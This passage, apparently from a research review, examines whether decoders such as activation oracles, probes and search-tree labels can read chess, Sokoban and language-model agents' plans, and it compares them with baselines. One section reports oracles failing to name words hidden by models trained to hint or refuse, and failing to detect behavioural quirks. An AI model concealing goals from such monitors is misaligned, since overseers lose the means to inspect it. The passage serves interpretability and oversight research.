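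This is easier to test with invented people. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model, the one the decoder reads, on made-up biographies, so only the target had learned about the people in them. When the traits fitted the names, such as a person with a Japanese-sounding name coming from Japan, the decoder scored more than twice as well as the text-only model, as it might if it were reading what the target had learned. But when they shuffled the traits among the people, the decoder's score collapsed, and its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned. Li and colleagues think the decoder's earlier lead came partly from practice at giving short answers, since they counted only the first 20 tokens.

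They also reversed the test by training the decoder, but not the target, on the invented facts. A decoder that reported only what the target contained should have scored zero. This one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question, because it supplied the facts itself.

Answering from recovered text is called text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe it in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) and point out that the standard training encourages it, because about 600,000 of an Activation Oracle's million training examples involve producing words near the activations. In one of their experiments, a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers chose 54 short phrases that appeared in both versions, like "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations on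 those words. The model's internal state should have differed between the versions, but for 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer for both about whether information was missing.

In another experiment, which comes close to asking about a plan, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why a reasoning model was about to write "Wait" and change course. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. When they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then planted different mistakes earlier in 15 pieces of reasoning while keeping the probed words the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its explanation, the new explanation repeated a keyword that appeared just before those words.

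Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, are more hopeful. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with a single activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The latter score beat that of a model given the full text. They also argue that bad scoring explains much of another failure, oracles' apparent inability to detect when a model was bending its reasoning to please a user. The oracle tends to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy was 50%, but its probabilities ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 83% of the time. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues also used this kind of ranking score and got only 60%. Bauer and colleagues' improved oracles did considerably better on a test that used the same words in different contexts.

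They also mention a result that they warn readers not to rely on. Early in the project, they trained a control model on the same task, giving it the full preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle.

### Decoders that learn not to read

A decoder can also fail to report information that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used copies of Qwen3-8B that had learned to hint at a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. For models trained only to give hints, oracles did worst when they had been trained on activations from the model they were reading. They named the hidden word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word and 94% for an oracle trained on the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

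A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information hadn't disappeared. Removing part of what the oracle had learned in its middle layers restored much of the probability it gave to the right word. The effect was smaller for models that had also learned to refuse direct questions. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports a similar failure, in which oracles trained from a model that already had a behavioural quirk rarely identified it.

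These experiments don't establish why it happens. One plausible explanation is that the hidden word was present throughout training and never changed a correct answer, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. If so, a chess decoder could have the same problem, because researchers train it on a single frozen agent. If that agent has a habitual aim that the training questions never depend on, the decoder may learn to leave it out.

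### How to run a board-only baseline

In chess, the equivalent of the text-only model is a board-only baseline, which answers the same questions from the position without the agent's activations. An untrained model isn't a fair opponent, as the invented people show, because the decoder has practised the task. A fair comparison needs several steps:

1. Start from the same language model and keep the questions, labels and amount of training the same.
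2. Replace the agent's activations with the position, either as a FEN string or through a new board encoder. The encoder is the fairer choice for a design like QUEEN, because the baseline would otherwise have nothing to match its large bridge.
3. If the agent can remember earlier moves, give the baseline those moves as well.
4. Score both models on the same new positions, and report separately the positions where the agent's choice differs from what a strong player would expect.

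Another check, which needs no further training, is to remove the activations from the finished decoder and ask again. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop version of Jakkli and colleagues' study, recommends making this standard. In their experiments on topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle without activations sometimes revealed more than one that had them. But a lower score without activations doesn't prove that the decoder reads a plan. A chess decoder would also lose the positions of the pieces, so its score would fall even if it only predicted outcomes. The check therefore can't replace a trained baseline.

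If the baseline does as well as the decoder, the test provides no evidence that the decoder reads plans. The decoder might still be reading them, but the questions don't require it. Beating the baseline is therefore necessary. It isn't sufficient, because a bare network's activations are a fixed function of the position. Anything that a decoder *g* can compute from the activations *h(s)*, some board-only model *f* could compute from the position *s* by first doing what Leela does:

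$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(y \mid q, s)\big] \;\le\; \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(y \mid q, h(s))\big]$$

The left side is the lowest loss any board-only model could reach on questions *q* with labels *y*, and the right side is the lowest loss any decoder could reach. With unlimited size and training, the baseline would never lose to the decoder. A real baseline loses because it is limited, so its deficit measures how much useful computation Leela has already done. Some of that computation could be a plan, but Leela also computes things like which pieces are under attack and who is winning. Activations may therefore be an easier input to predict from even if the decoder reads no plan. Someone given a list of threats will predict the next few moves better than someone given only a diagram, without learning what the player intends.

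Another useful control would be to train a third model on the same labels with activations from a different chess network of similar strength. If this model did as well as the decoder, the decoder's advantage over the baseline would come from general chess knowledge. If the decoder did better, that would suggest it was using something specific to the agent, though this might be the agent's move probabilities rather than a plan.

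Beating a baseline is much stronger evidence when the visible input can't contain the answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used the secret-word game from Karvonen and colleagues with 20 words and 20 copies of the target model. Without activations, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 copies, so no method could be right more than one time in 20. The four oracles they tested were right between 17% and 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and how they asked. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test with a decoder that had learned to describe activations well enough for another network to rebuild them. The decoder gave different answers when the same text was run through models with different secret words, and it named the right word at 12% to 25%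 of the positions compared.

A chess version of the secret-word tests would need several agents that have different plans in the same position. A model given only the board, and not which agent is playing, would have to give the same answer for all of them. But the secret-word tests work because the researchers chose the words and so knew the right answers, and for chess agents somebody would first have to know the plans.

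A decoder can also give different answers for different agents without reading their plans. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit what a person can see. Similarly, a chess decoder could list three reasonable plans and use irrelevant details of the activations to choose one.

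### What a value estimate leaves out

Since labels in words are so easy to satisfy, it might be better to compute the plan from the numbers an agent already uses. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a Q-function, *Q(s, a)*, which gives the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. An agent with a high Q-value for a move presumably expects something good to follow, and it would be useful to know what.

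Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that the Q-function doesn't generally reveal this. In their example, an agent starts at a fork and can take an upper or a lower route. Each route leads to a junction with two exits. On the upper route the exits pay 2 and 1, on the lower route they also pay 2 and 1, and nothing else pays anything. The agent takes the better exit either way, so

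$$Q(\text{start}, \text{upper}) = 0 + 2 = 2, \qquad Q(\text{start}, \text{lower}) = 0 + 2 = 2.$$

Knowing that the agent values the start at 2 isn't enough to tell which route it expects to take. They prove that whenever an environment has more than one optimal policy, no method applied after training can recover the expected future from the values.

Ties make the proof short, but information is lost even without them. A Q-value multiplies the expected number of visits to each state and action by its reward and adds up the results, and many sets of visits give the same total. A value of 6 could mean a guaranteed reward of 6 or a 60% chance of 10. Someone with the whole Q-function and the rules of the environment can follow the highest values from state to state to see where the agent actually goes, but this may differ from the future its estimates are based on.

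Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Next to each Q-value, they keep a "belief map" *H(s, a)*, a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state and action from there on. Each time learning changes a Q-value, the same kind of update changes the map:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

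Here *α* is the learning rate, *γ* the discount on later rewards, **1** a single visit to the current state and action, *s′* the next state and *a\** the action with the highest Q-value there. In this example, *α* = 0.5, *γ* = 1 and every entry starts at zero. On its first run, the agent takes the upper route and the exit with a reward of 2. The exit's Q-value rises to 1, and its map records half a visit to the exit. The upper route's map records half a visit to the route itself. On the second run, the upper route's Q-value rises to 0.5, and its map now records three quarters of a visit to the route and a quarter of a visit to the exit. Multiplying that quarter of a visit by the reward of 2 gives 0.5, the same as the route's Q-value. After many runs, the route's map approaches one full visit to the route and one to the exit, and its Q-value approaches 2. The upper and lower routes then have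 equal Q-values but different maps.

A blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of past hands stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map explained why, because it exaggerated the chance of going bust after another card. Simulating the agent's future play wouldn't have shown this exaggeration, because the simulation deals cards at the real odds.

The match between map and value is exact only for agents that store their values in a table and start them at zero. Yau and colleagues also use belief maps with neural networks, but without that guarantee. The recording has to happen during training, so nobody can add it to a Leela network that has already been trained. For complex games, Yau and colleagues suggest recording concepts instead of complete states. The explanation for a chess move might then be that it will lead to a pinned knight.

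By the definition of a plan used here, the resulting map is a predicted future, though Yau and colleagues call it the agent's intention. The agent chooses its actions from the Q-values without using the map, and the map includes everything the agent expects, even outcomes it isn't trying to reach. The blackjack agent, for example, expected to go bust if it drew a card.

### What behaviour leaves out

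Behaviour doesn't determine the agent's goal either. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from what an agent does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Many other reward functions usually fit the same behaviour too.

In the two-key maze, for example, suppose one agent gets a reward of 10 for going through the door, while a second gets 4 for picking up a key and 6 for going through the door. Both lose 0.1 per step. Each receives a total of 10, minus its step penalties, for completing the maze, so both should fetch a key and go straight to the door. For the first agent the key is only a means of getting out, but the second also gets a reward for picking it up.

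*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for different kinds of data, including optimal behaviour, even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, but rewards that favour the same behaviour there can favour different behaviour elsewhere. If we brick up the door in the maze, the first agent has no reason to move, but the second should still go and get a key. We can't determine whether to label the key as a means or as part of the goal from runs with the door in place, however many we record.

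## Realized future trajectories as labels

An agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal, but a plan concerns what the agent will do, which can be observed later. This suggests an easy way to get labels. Researchers can run the agent, saving its activations and recording its actions at every step. When the episode (one complete game or puzzle) is over, they label each saved step with the actions that followed. This is called hindsight labelling, and the recorded actions that followed a step are its realized trajectory.

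For a chess agent, a program could save the activations at move 20 and later label them with moves 21 to 30. This requires no guesswork, and the agent can play millions of games. The labels are exact for what the agent did over those ten moves, but they are only a substitute for labels of what it was planning at move 20.

Some researchers only need to know what an agent will do. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) wanted to anticipate agents' behavior in deployment so that people can work with them and prevent disasters. They compared agents that plan explicitly, agents that plan implicitly and agents that don't plan. One of their methods predicts an agent's actions from its inner computations. For this method, the explicit planners' plans, which a researcher can read directly, were significantly more informative than the other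 agents' activations. The other method runs the agent in a learned model of its environment and records what it does, which is a sensible way to predict a trajectory but doesn't involve reading plans.

### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues used hindsight labels to look for plans in their Sokoban agent. At each step, they gave each of the 64 squares two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent next steps onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it next pushes a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event doesn't happen after that step.

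Suppose a box stands on c4, in chess coordinates, and the agent later pushes it right three times to a target on f4. Before the first push, the box label for c4, d4 and e4 is "right", and for f4 it is "never". After the first push, the label for c4 changes to "never" if no other box will leave that square. Nobody can fill in these labels before the episode ends, because "never" depends on every remaining step.

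Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on about 107,000 steps from 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The smallest probe has 160 parameters and takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent stores for one square. A baseline probe of the same kind takes the observation as input instead, meaning what currently stands on that square.

Plain accuracy would flatter the baseline, because the agent never returns to most squares. Bush and colleagues therefore report F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's "left" answers that are correct with the share of true "left" squares that it finds. A score of 1 is perfect. These are the results for the middle of the agent's three layers:

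| Label | Agent's approach, from activations | Agent's approach, baseline | Box push, from activations | Box push, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The zeros are unsurprising, because a probe given only the fact that a square is empty can do little except predict "never". A baseline that also reads the eight neighbouring squares scores 0.46 for the agent's approach and 0.52 for box pushes, averaged over the five labels. Probes that read the same patch of activations score 0.89 and 0.95. The baseline is still a linear classifier, so it can't trace a route around walls. The comparison shows that the agent has already worked out much of its route and stored the result square by square, but it doesn't show how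 well a large model could predict the same labels from the whole board.

The probe's small size is a great advantage because a probe with 160 parameters can't have learned to solve Sokoban, so any information it decodes about the route must already be in the activations. A language model with billions of parameters might instead work out the route itself.

The way researchers divide the future into labels also matters. Bush and colleagues used the same kind of record to label the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many parameters, but they only slightly beat their baseline. The agent apparently represents what will happen on each square rather than which move it will make at each step. If it intends to push two boxes along two routes, the squares show both routes but not which comes first. Someone who trained a decoder only on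 "What will the agent do in six steps?" might wrongly conclude from its poor answers that the agent had no plan.

### From records to questions and answers

A program can easily turn such records into training examples for a language decoder. It takes the saved activations, fills a square or a box into a question template, and looks up the answer. The box on c4 might yield these:

| What the record contains | Question about the future | The same label as a plan question |
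|---|---|---|
| The next box to leave d4 goes right | "Which way will the agent next push a box off d4?" "Right." | "Which way does the agent plan to push a box off d4?" "Right." |
| No box leaves b7 again | "Will the agent push a box off b7 again?" "No." | "Does the agent plan to push a box off b7?" "No." |
| The box on c4 ends on f4 | "Where will the box on c4 end up?" "On the target on f4." | "Where does the agent want the box on c4?" "On the target on f4." |

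The answers in the second column are ground truth. The third column has the same answers with a different verb, and nothing in the record supports the change. A decoder trained on the third column learns to use "plan" and "want" instead of "will".

A short calculation shows what training on such labels rewards. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the decoder gives each answer the probability with which it actually occurs, given the question *q* and the activations *h(s)*. If *m* stands for the plan the agent has at that moment (including no plan) and *y* for what later happens, then the best possible decoder answers with

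$$p^*(y \mid q, h(s)) = \sum_m \Pr(m \mid h(s))\,\Pr(y \mid m, h(s)).$$

The first factor is the probability that the agent has plan *m*, and the second is the probability that an agent with that plan ends up doing *y*. Even if the activations reveal the plan with certainty, the prediction still depends on the second factor. The decoder with the lowest loss therefore predicts what the agent ends up doing, which matches the plan only if agents always end up doing what they planned.

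In the maze with the faulty gate, for example, hindsight labels for the third step will be "key B" 60% of the time, although the agent always sets out for key A. A decoder that gives key B a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. A decoder that correctly reports the plan, with a probability of 0.9 for key A and 0.1 for key B, has an average loss of 1.42. More data won't lower the second decoder's average loss, because 60% of the labels will still be "key B".

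### One set of activations with two futures

To test whether their agent uses extra time, Bush and colleagues forced it to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation before it could act. They applied their probes after every round and compared the predictions with what the agent eventually did. The F1 score rose over the rounds. They treat the probes' predictions at each round as the agent's plan at that point, and the score as a measure of the plan's quality.

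This seems the natural reading, but if the score starts low because the agent's first plan was different from its final one, then the hindsight label for the first round does not match the plan the agent had at the time.

Bush and colleagues made 80 levels by hand for each of four corridor lengths (2, 6, 10 and 14). In each level, a box and its target lie at the end of a corridor, and the entrance to the corridor is itself a target, with another box right next to it. Pushing the near box onto the near target is tempting, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps of thinking time, from the shortest corridor to the longest. This fits an agent that searches backwards from the far end and needs longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor.

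They show five of the longest levels in detail. After the third round, the probes indicate that the agent is about to make the tempting push. If it has to act then, it makes the push and fails. If it has to wait, the probes show a route growing back along the corridor until it reaches the entrance. The agent then changes its mind, moves the near box out of the way and solves the level. Its activations after the third round are the same in both cases, because it has seen the same board and done the same computation. But labels based on what the agent does later are opposite in the two cases, because the experimenter made it act in one and wait in the other.

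We could fix this case by always having the agent act immediately from the saved moment. That would give us a good label for the next move. It would help less with later moves, because the agent gets three new rounds of computation before each one.

### A plan decoder for a language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues applied hindsight labels to a language model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in words, and then chose one step up, down, left or right. The researchers saved its activations on three tokens just before the reasoning and three just after, and trained a small transformer on 3,000 trajectories to read the plan from these activations.

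This network, which the paper calls a plan decoder, is trained to predict the next ten actions that the model actually took. Arghal and colleagues designed it to predict all ten at once, so no prediction can build on an earlier one. Paths through a grid often run straight, so a decoder that predicted one action at a time could follow "right, right" with a third "right" without any help from the activations, and the result would look like a coherent plan. The chess decoders lack this safeguard because they write their answers word by word, and each word depends on those before it.

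Arghal and colleagues count a prediction as correct up to step *N* only if all of the first *N* actions match. Random guessing would succeed with probability 0.25^*N*, or about 0.1% for five actions. Their best decoder predicted the first action correctly 41.5% of the time from the activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it. The activations after reasoning gave better predictions for up to four actions. From five actions on, the earlier activations did better, with 7.3% for five, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning sharpens the choice of the next step but loses information about the longer route.

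Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A decoder could beat it by reading the positions of the agent and the goal from the activations and predicting moves toward the goal. The activations do contain this information. Other probes by the same researchers reconstructed the contents of the grid with about 75% accuracy before reasoning and 60% after it. The earlier activations may therefore be better for long predictions because they represent the grid more accurately, rather than because they contain a longer plan.

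Arghal and colleagues argue that the decoder is not finding its own way through the grid. If it were, a larger decoder should do better, but the four-layer version did worse than the two-layer version after reasoning. This is some evidence, but a larger network can also do worse because it overfits a training set of only 3,000 trajectories. Giving a decoder the grid instead of the activations would be a more direct test.

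The low figures for longer sequences are just as hard to interpret. The model reasons again before every step, and in the behavioural tests it sampled its actions with some randomness. By the seventh action, it has had six more chances to decide differently. The 3.8% figure could mean that the model had no seven-step plan, that it had one and dropped it, or that the decoder couldn't find the plan.

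### When the trajectory departs from the plan

In five Sokoban levels, Bush and colleagues waited until their agent had begun to plan a direct route for a box, then added a wall across that route. In each case, the agent worked out a detour over the next few steps. A hindsight label for the first step would contain the detour, although at that time the wall didn't exist and the probes showed the direct route.

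How much damage replanning does depends on how often it happens. Suppose that before each action there is a 10% chance that the agent replaces its plan with a different one. The probability that a ten-step plan survives intact is then

$$(1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

A decoder that read the agent's plan perfectly would match the full ten-step record only about 35% of the time. The first action would match in 90% of cases, the fifth in 59% and the tenth in 35%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that a new plan never contains the same actions as the old one. Real plans usually overlap, so the agreement would be somewhat better. But the result is very sensitive to the rate of replanning and to the length of the plan:

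| Chance of replanning before each step | 5-step plan survives | 10-step plan survives | 30-step plan survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Researchers can't directly count how often a given agent changes its plan, because they would have to know its plan at each step.

Chance or errors in execution can also make an agent's trajectory depart from its plan, even when the agent doesn't change its mind. For example, it may slide into the wrong branch on a slippery floor. An agent that samples its actions from its policy will also sometimes take a move it gave a probability of only 2%, and the record doesn't show whether it favoured that move. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by having their trained agent always take its highest-rated action.

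In chess, the opponent can prevent a plan from being carried out. Suppose White aims at mate on h7, and Black sees the threat and defends by giving up a pawn on the queenside. White takes the pawn and wins the endgame forty moves later. A label based on the moves played would be "White wins a pawn on the queenside", which omits the attack on h7 that made Black give up the pawn. Good plans against good opponents may be especially likely to be missing from such labels, since the opponent has the most reason to prevent them.

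The realized trajectory also omits the agent's alternative plans. An agent may have prepared a different reply to each of three moves by its opponent, but the trajectory will contain only one of them. It also leaves out the routes the agent considered and rejected, so it can't be used to label answers to questions like "What else did the agent consider?"

Meta's researchers had to attach plans to language several years before anyone built a chess decoder. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented CICERO, an agent for a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Its language model learned to negotiate from more than 40,000 games between people. To train it, according to Meta AI, the team developed techniques that automatically annotated messages with the moves the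 players were planning, called intents.

No file recorded those players' plans, so the annotations had to be inferences. In Diplomacy, the moves a player finally submits can be a very poor label for what she planned earlier, even though they are the obvious candidate. A player who writes "I'll support you into Munich" and then doesn't may have meant it and changed her mind after a message from somebody else, or she may have been lying from the start.

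CICERO didn't depend on such inferences during its own games, because a separate strategic component first chose a plan, which then controlled what the language model wrote. Anyone labeling one of CICERO's messages could have copied the plan given to the language model. In a chess network that computes its move in a single pass, no component passes a finished plan to another.

### Scoring answers by running the agent

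One can also test an answer by changing the situation and seeing whether the agent does what the answer implies, rather than comparing the answer with what happened. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on this idea. The benchmark uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one loses reward for attacking monsters. Ten of its 41 scenarios include a question about plans, which is "What is the model's immediate plan?" in six and "What is the model's future plan?" in four.

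A language model writes five tests based on the answer. Each test has a claim from the answer, a change to the game state, and the action the agent should take if the claim is true. For example, if the claim is that the agent is collecting wood to build a pickaxe, the change might be to put plenty of wood in its inventory, and the prediction would be that it stops walking towards the tree. A program then makes the change, runs the agent for one step and compares its action with the predicted one. The score is the share of correct predictions.

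On the plan questions, a language model with no access to the agent scored 0.17. Systems that also had standard explanation tools, such as estimates of which features matter most, scored between 0.11 and 0.17. Kim and colleagues' system scored 0.48. It drafts an answer, splits it into claims, and tests the doubtful ones on the agent before it replies. All the language-model systems got nearly perfect marks for fluency and relevance on these questions, so a reader could not tell from the answers which ones were wrong.

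Unlike a single record, the test can separate agents that happened to do the same thing, such as the planner and the left-turning agent in the maze. But each test checks only one action, and none checks whether a sequence of future actions exists inside the agent. The three agents are fairly small networks that choose an action from the current observation. They may well have no plans, in which case the best answer to "What is the model's future plan?" is that it has none. But an answer that accurately listed an agent's habits ("it eats when its food runs low") could get full marks.

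The score of 0.48 also needs some caution. The winning system prepares its answers with the same state-editing tool that the benchmark uses to grade them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give a rival system the same number of extra queries to the agent, and that each answer gets its own set of tests, so a simple answer may get easier ones.

### Deterministic puzzles and competent agents

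A defender of hindsight labels can reply that most of these problems come from badly chosen environments. Sokoban is deterministic and has no opponent, and the agent always takes its highest-rated action. The agent also solves 97.3% of levels it has never seen, so it has little reason to abandon its plans, and what it does should be close to what it planned.

This is largely right about the labels. Chance, opponents and execution errors don't affect them here. Replanning can still make a label wrong, as the corridor levels show, but it is probably rare enough in ordinary levels that most labels are correct. Bush and colleagues found that the plans their probes decoded often contained mistakes, usually small ones in the agent's own path, and that the agent almost always corrected them later. A small probe can tolerate a few wrong labels because it lacks the capacity to learn the exceptions.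 Hindsight labels worked well here for finding where an agent might be storing its plan, and Bush and colleagues could then check the result by altering those representations to steer the agent onto a longer route.

The same conditions also make the agent easier to predict without reading its plan. A model that knows the rules can work out a good solution, and a competent agent will often choose it. So the label is most likely to match the plan in the settings where a model is also most likely to predict the label without reading the plan. A weak or eccentric agent's behavior would be easier to distinguish from a general forecast, but it would also give noisier labels.

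The useful cases lie between these extremes, where a competent agent has several good options. Four boxes can be paired with four targets in 24 ways, and a level may have more than one good solution even though walls rule out many of these pairings. Bush and colleagues also found levels in which the agent kept to its old route after they opened a shorter one by removing a wall. In those levels the probes showed the longer route, which a strong solver wouldn't have predicted from the new board.

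But a decoder can learn an agent's preferences too. In one of Arghal and colleagues' mazes, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67% of its runs. A decoder trained on records of those runs could answer "it plans to get the key" every time and be right about two times out of three, without using the activations.

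## Monte Carlo tree search records as labels

A game record shows the moves an agent played but not the ones it considered and rejected. A program that searches before it moves stores many of those in a tree of positions, with an evaluation of each. Researchers can save this tree and use it to get exact answers about the search to questions like "What does it expect after this move?" and "What else did it consider?" Whether those answers also apply to the agent depends on which agent the decoder is reading.

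### How the search builds its tree

AlphaZero and Leela both use a network to guide their search. For a position *s*, the policy head gives each legal move *a* a prior probability *P(s, a)*, and the value head rates the position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). For each move in the tree, the program also stores *N(s, a)*, the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q(s, a)*, the average value of the positions it led to. One simulation has four steps:

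1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. AlphaZero's score is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where *N(s)* is the number of visits to the position and *c* controls how much the search explores.

2. **Expansion.** The program adds the new position to the tree.
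3. **Evaluation.** The network processes the new position once, which gives its value and the priors for its moves.
4. **Backup.** The program carries the value back along the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each average. It flips the sign at every step, because a good position for White is a bad one for Black.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. (During training games it often picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, for variety.)

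The first term of the score favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high prior from the network and that the search has rarely tried. Suppose moves A, B and C have priors of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and *c* is 1.25. After nine simulations, B might have seven visits and the others one each. B's bonus is then 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/8, or about 0.33, and A's is 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2, or about 0.38. If the average values so far are 0.2 for B and 0.3 for A, their scores are 0.53 and 0.68. C's bonus is only 0.19, so the tenth simulation goes to A unless C's average value is much higher than A's.

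### What 800 simulations leave behind

Suppose the search runs for 800 simulations and ends with 480 visits to A, 240 to B and 80 to C, so it plays A. Without search, the network would have played B, to which it gives a probability of 0.7.

| What the tree contains | In this example | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | A 480, B 240, C 80 | "Which move does the search prefer?" |
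| Average values | A 0.30, B 0.21, C 0.27 | "How good is B, according to the search?" |
| Principal variation | A, then the most visited move at each later position | "How does the search expect the game to go on?" |
| Rejected branches | The lines that begin with B and C | "What happens after B?" |

The values in the table are invented, but they fit the counts. The search always picks the move with the highest score, so late in a search the moves it keeps trying have nearly equal scores. B's bonus is still 0.10 and A's has shrunk to 0.01, so B's average value must be about 0.09 lower than A's.

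C has a higher average value than B, although B has three times as many visits. The search kept returning to B because the network initially rated it highly. A program that ranked the moves by visits would therefore produce the incorrect label "B is the second-best move according to the search".

The principal variation also gets less reliable with depth. If 60% of the visits at every position go to the most popular move, then in a search of 800 simulations, 480 support the first move of the line, 62 support the fifth and only 5 support the tenth. Anyone who turns these lines into labels should cut them off where the visits fall below a minimum. The program's own moves in the line could be part of a plan, but every second move is a prediction of what the opponent will do.

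The search tree contains no verbal explanations. A program could truthfully answer "Why not B?" by giving the opponent's reply that lowers B's value. But if A starts an attack on h7, the tree contains only the attacking moves and their values, and someone has to infer the purpose of those moves.

### Agents that act by search

If the agent chooses its moves by search, the search tree is part of how it decides. The search forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses the result to determine the move, so it explicitly meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. Among the substitutes for a plan label, a saved search tree comes closest to a recorded plan.

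In 2024, Chung and colleagues measured how much such a record helps predict what an agent will do next. They trained four Sokoban agents for 25 million steps each. For each agent, they trained a predictor on the current state and action, with or without information from inside the agent.

| Agent | How it chooses its actions | What the predictor received from inside |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned model of the game, 100 simulations per move | The most visited line |
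| Thinker | A network that has learned how to use such a model | All the lines it simulated, usually only a few |
| DRC | A recurrent network without a model, the design that Bush and colleagues probed | Its hidden states at each round of computation |
| IMPALA | A network without a model or any sign of planning | Its last convolutional layer |

The predictor's output counted as correct only if all five of the agent's next actions were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% without information about the agent's internals and 87% with the most visited line from its search. Thinker's lines helped about as much. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately.

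Chung and colleagues suggest that this moderate improvement could come from plans in the hidden states, or from the hidden states presenting the position in a form that is easier to learn from. The researchers did not try to distinguish between these explanations. IMPALA's improvement fits the second better, because they included IMPALA as the agent that doesn't plan.

MuZero's line is an imperfect guide to its later moves, partly because MuZero searches again before every move and the new search may choose a different one. The predictor also makes mistakes. If changes of plan explained the whole shortfall, MuZero would be keeping to its line about 97% of the time at each step, since 0.97 to the fifth power is roughly 0.87. Researchers can measure how often a search agent's line changes, rather than estimate it, by comparing each tree's principal variation with the next one.

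In another experiment, Chung and colleagues deliberately made the learned models inaccurate. One model was so small that it showed the player pushing a box through a wall. Action predictions based on the search agents' plans generally lost less accuracy than those made by simulating the other two agents in a faulty model. This makes sense if the record is a plan, because an agent will still try to carry out its plan when the forecast behind it is wrong. Results were mixed for predicting whether the agent would step on a particular square, which also depends on the forecast.

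But the activations on the current position come from the single pass that starts the search, so they contain nothing that the 800 simulations found. In the example, they favour B. A decoder that reads only those activations and answers "A" is predicting the result of a search that hasn't happened yet. To report the result, it would need the activations from positions inside the tree, or the tree itself, which can be turned into text without using activations.

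### Why one line is not a strategy

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) turns a tree into text in this way, but the tree is built from the recommendations of the chess engine Stockfish. Cui and colleagues define a complete strategy as a mapping from positions to moves, so it covers every reply the opponent could make, whereas a principal variation covers only one sequence of replies. If the opponent moves three times and has about 35 legal moves each time, there are roughly 43,000 sequences. They keep only the three best replies at each turn, which leaves 27 sequences, and a language model describes the resulting tree.

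Each description is tested by a player who tries to solve the puzzle with its help. The score is Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning from the final position. In the easier version, the opponent always makes the engine's top reply. In the harder version, the test tries three replies at each turn and continues with the one that the player handles worst. The players were 30 students and OpenAI's language model o3. The 30 puzzles came from a chess manual, and the best possible score on them was 0.722.

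| Player and description | Top reply only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
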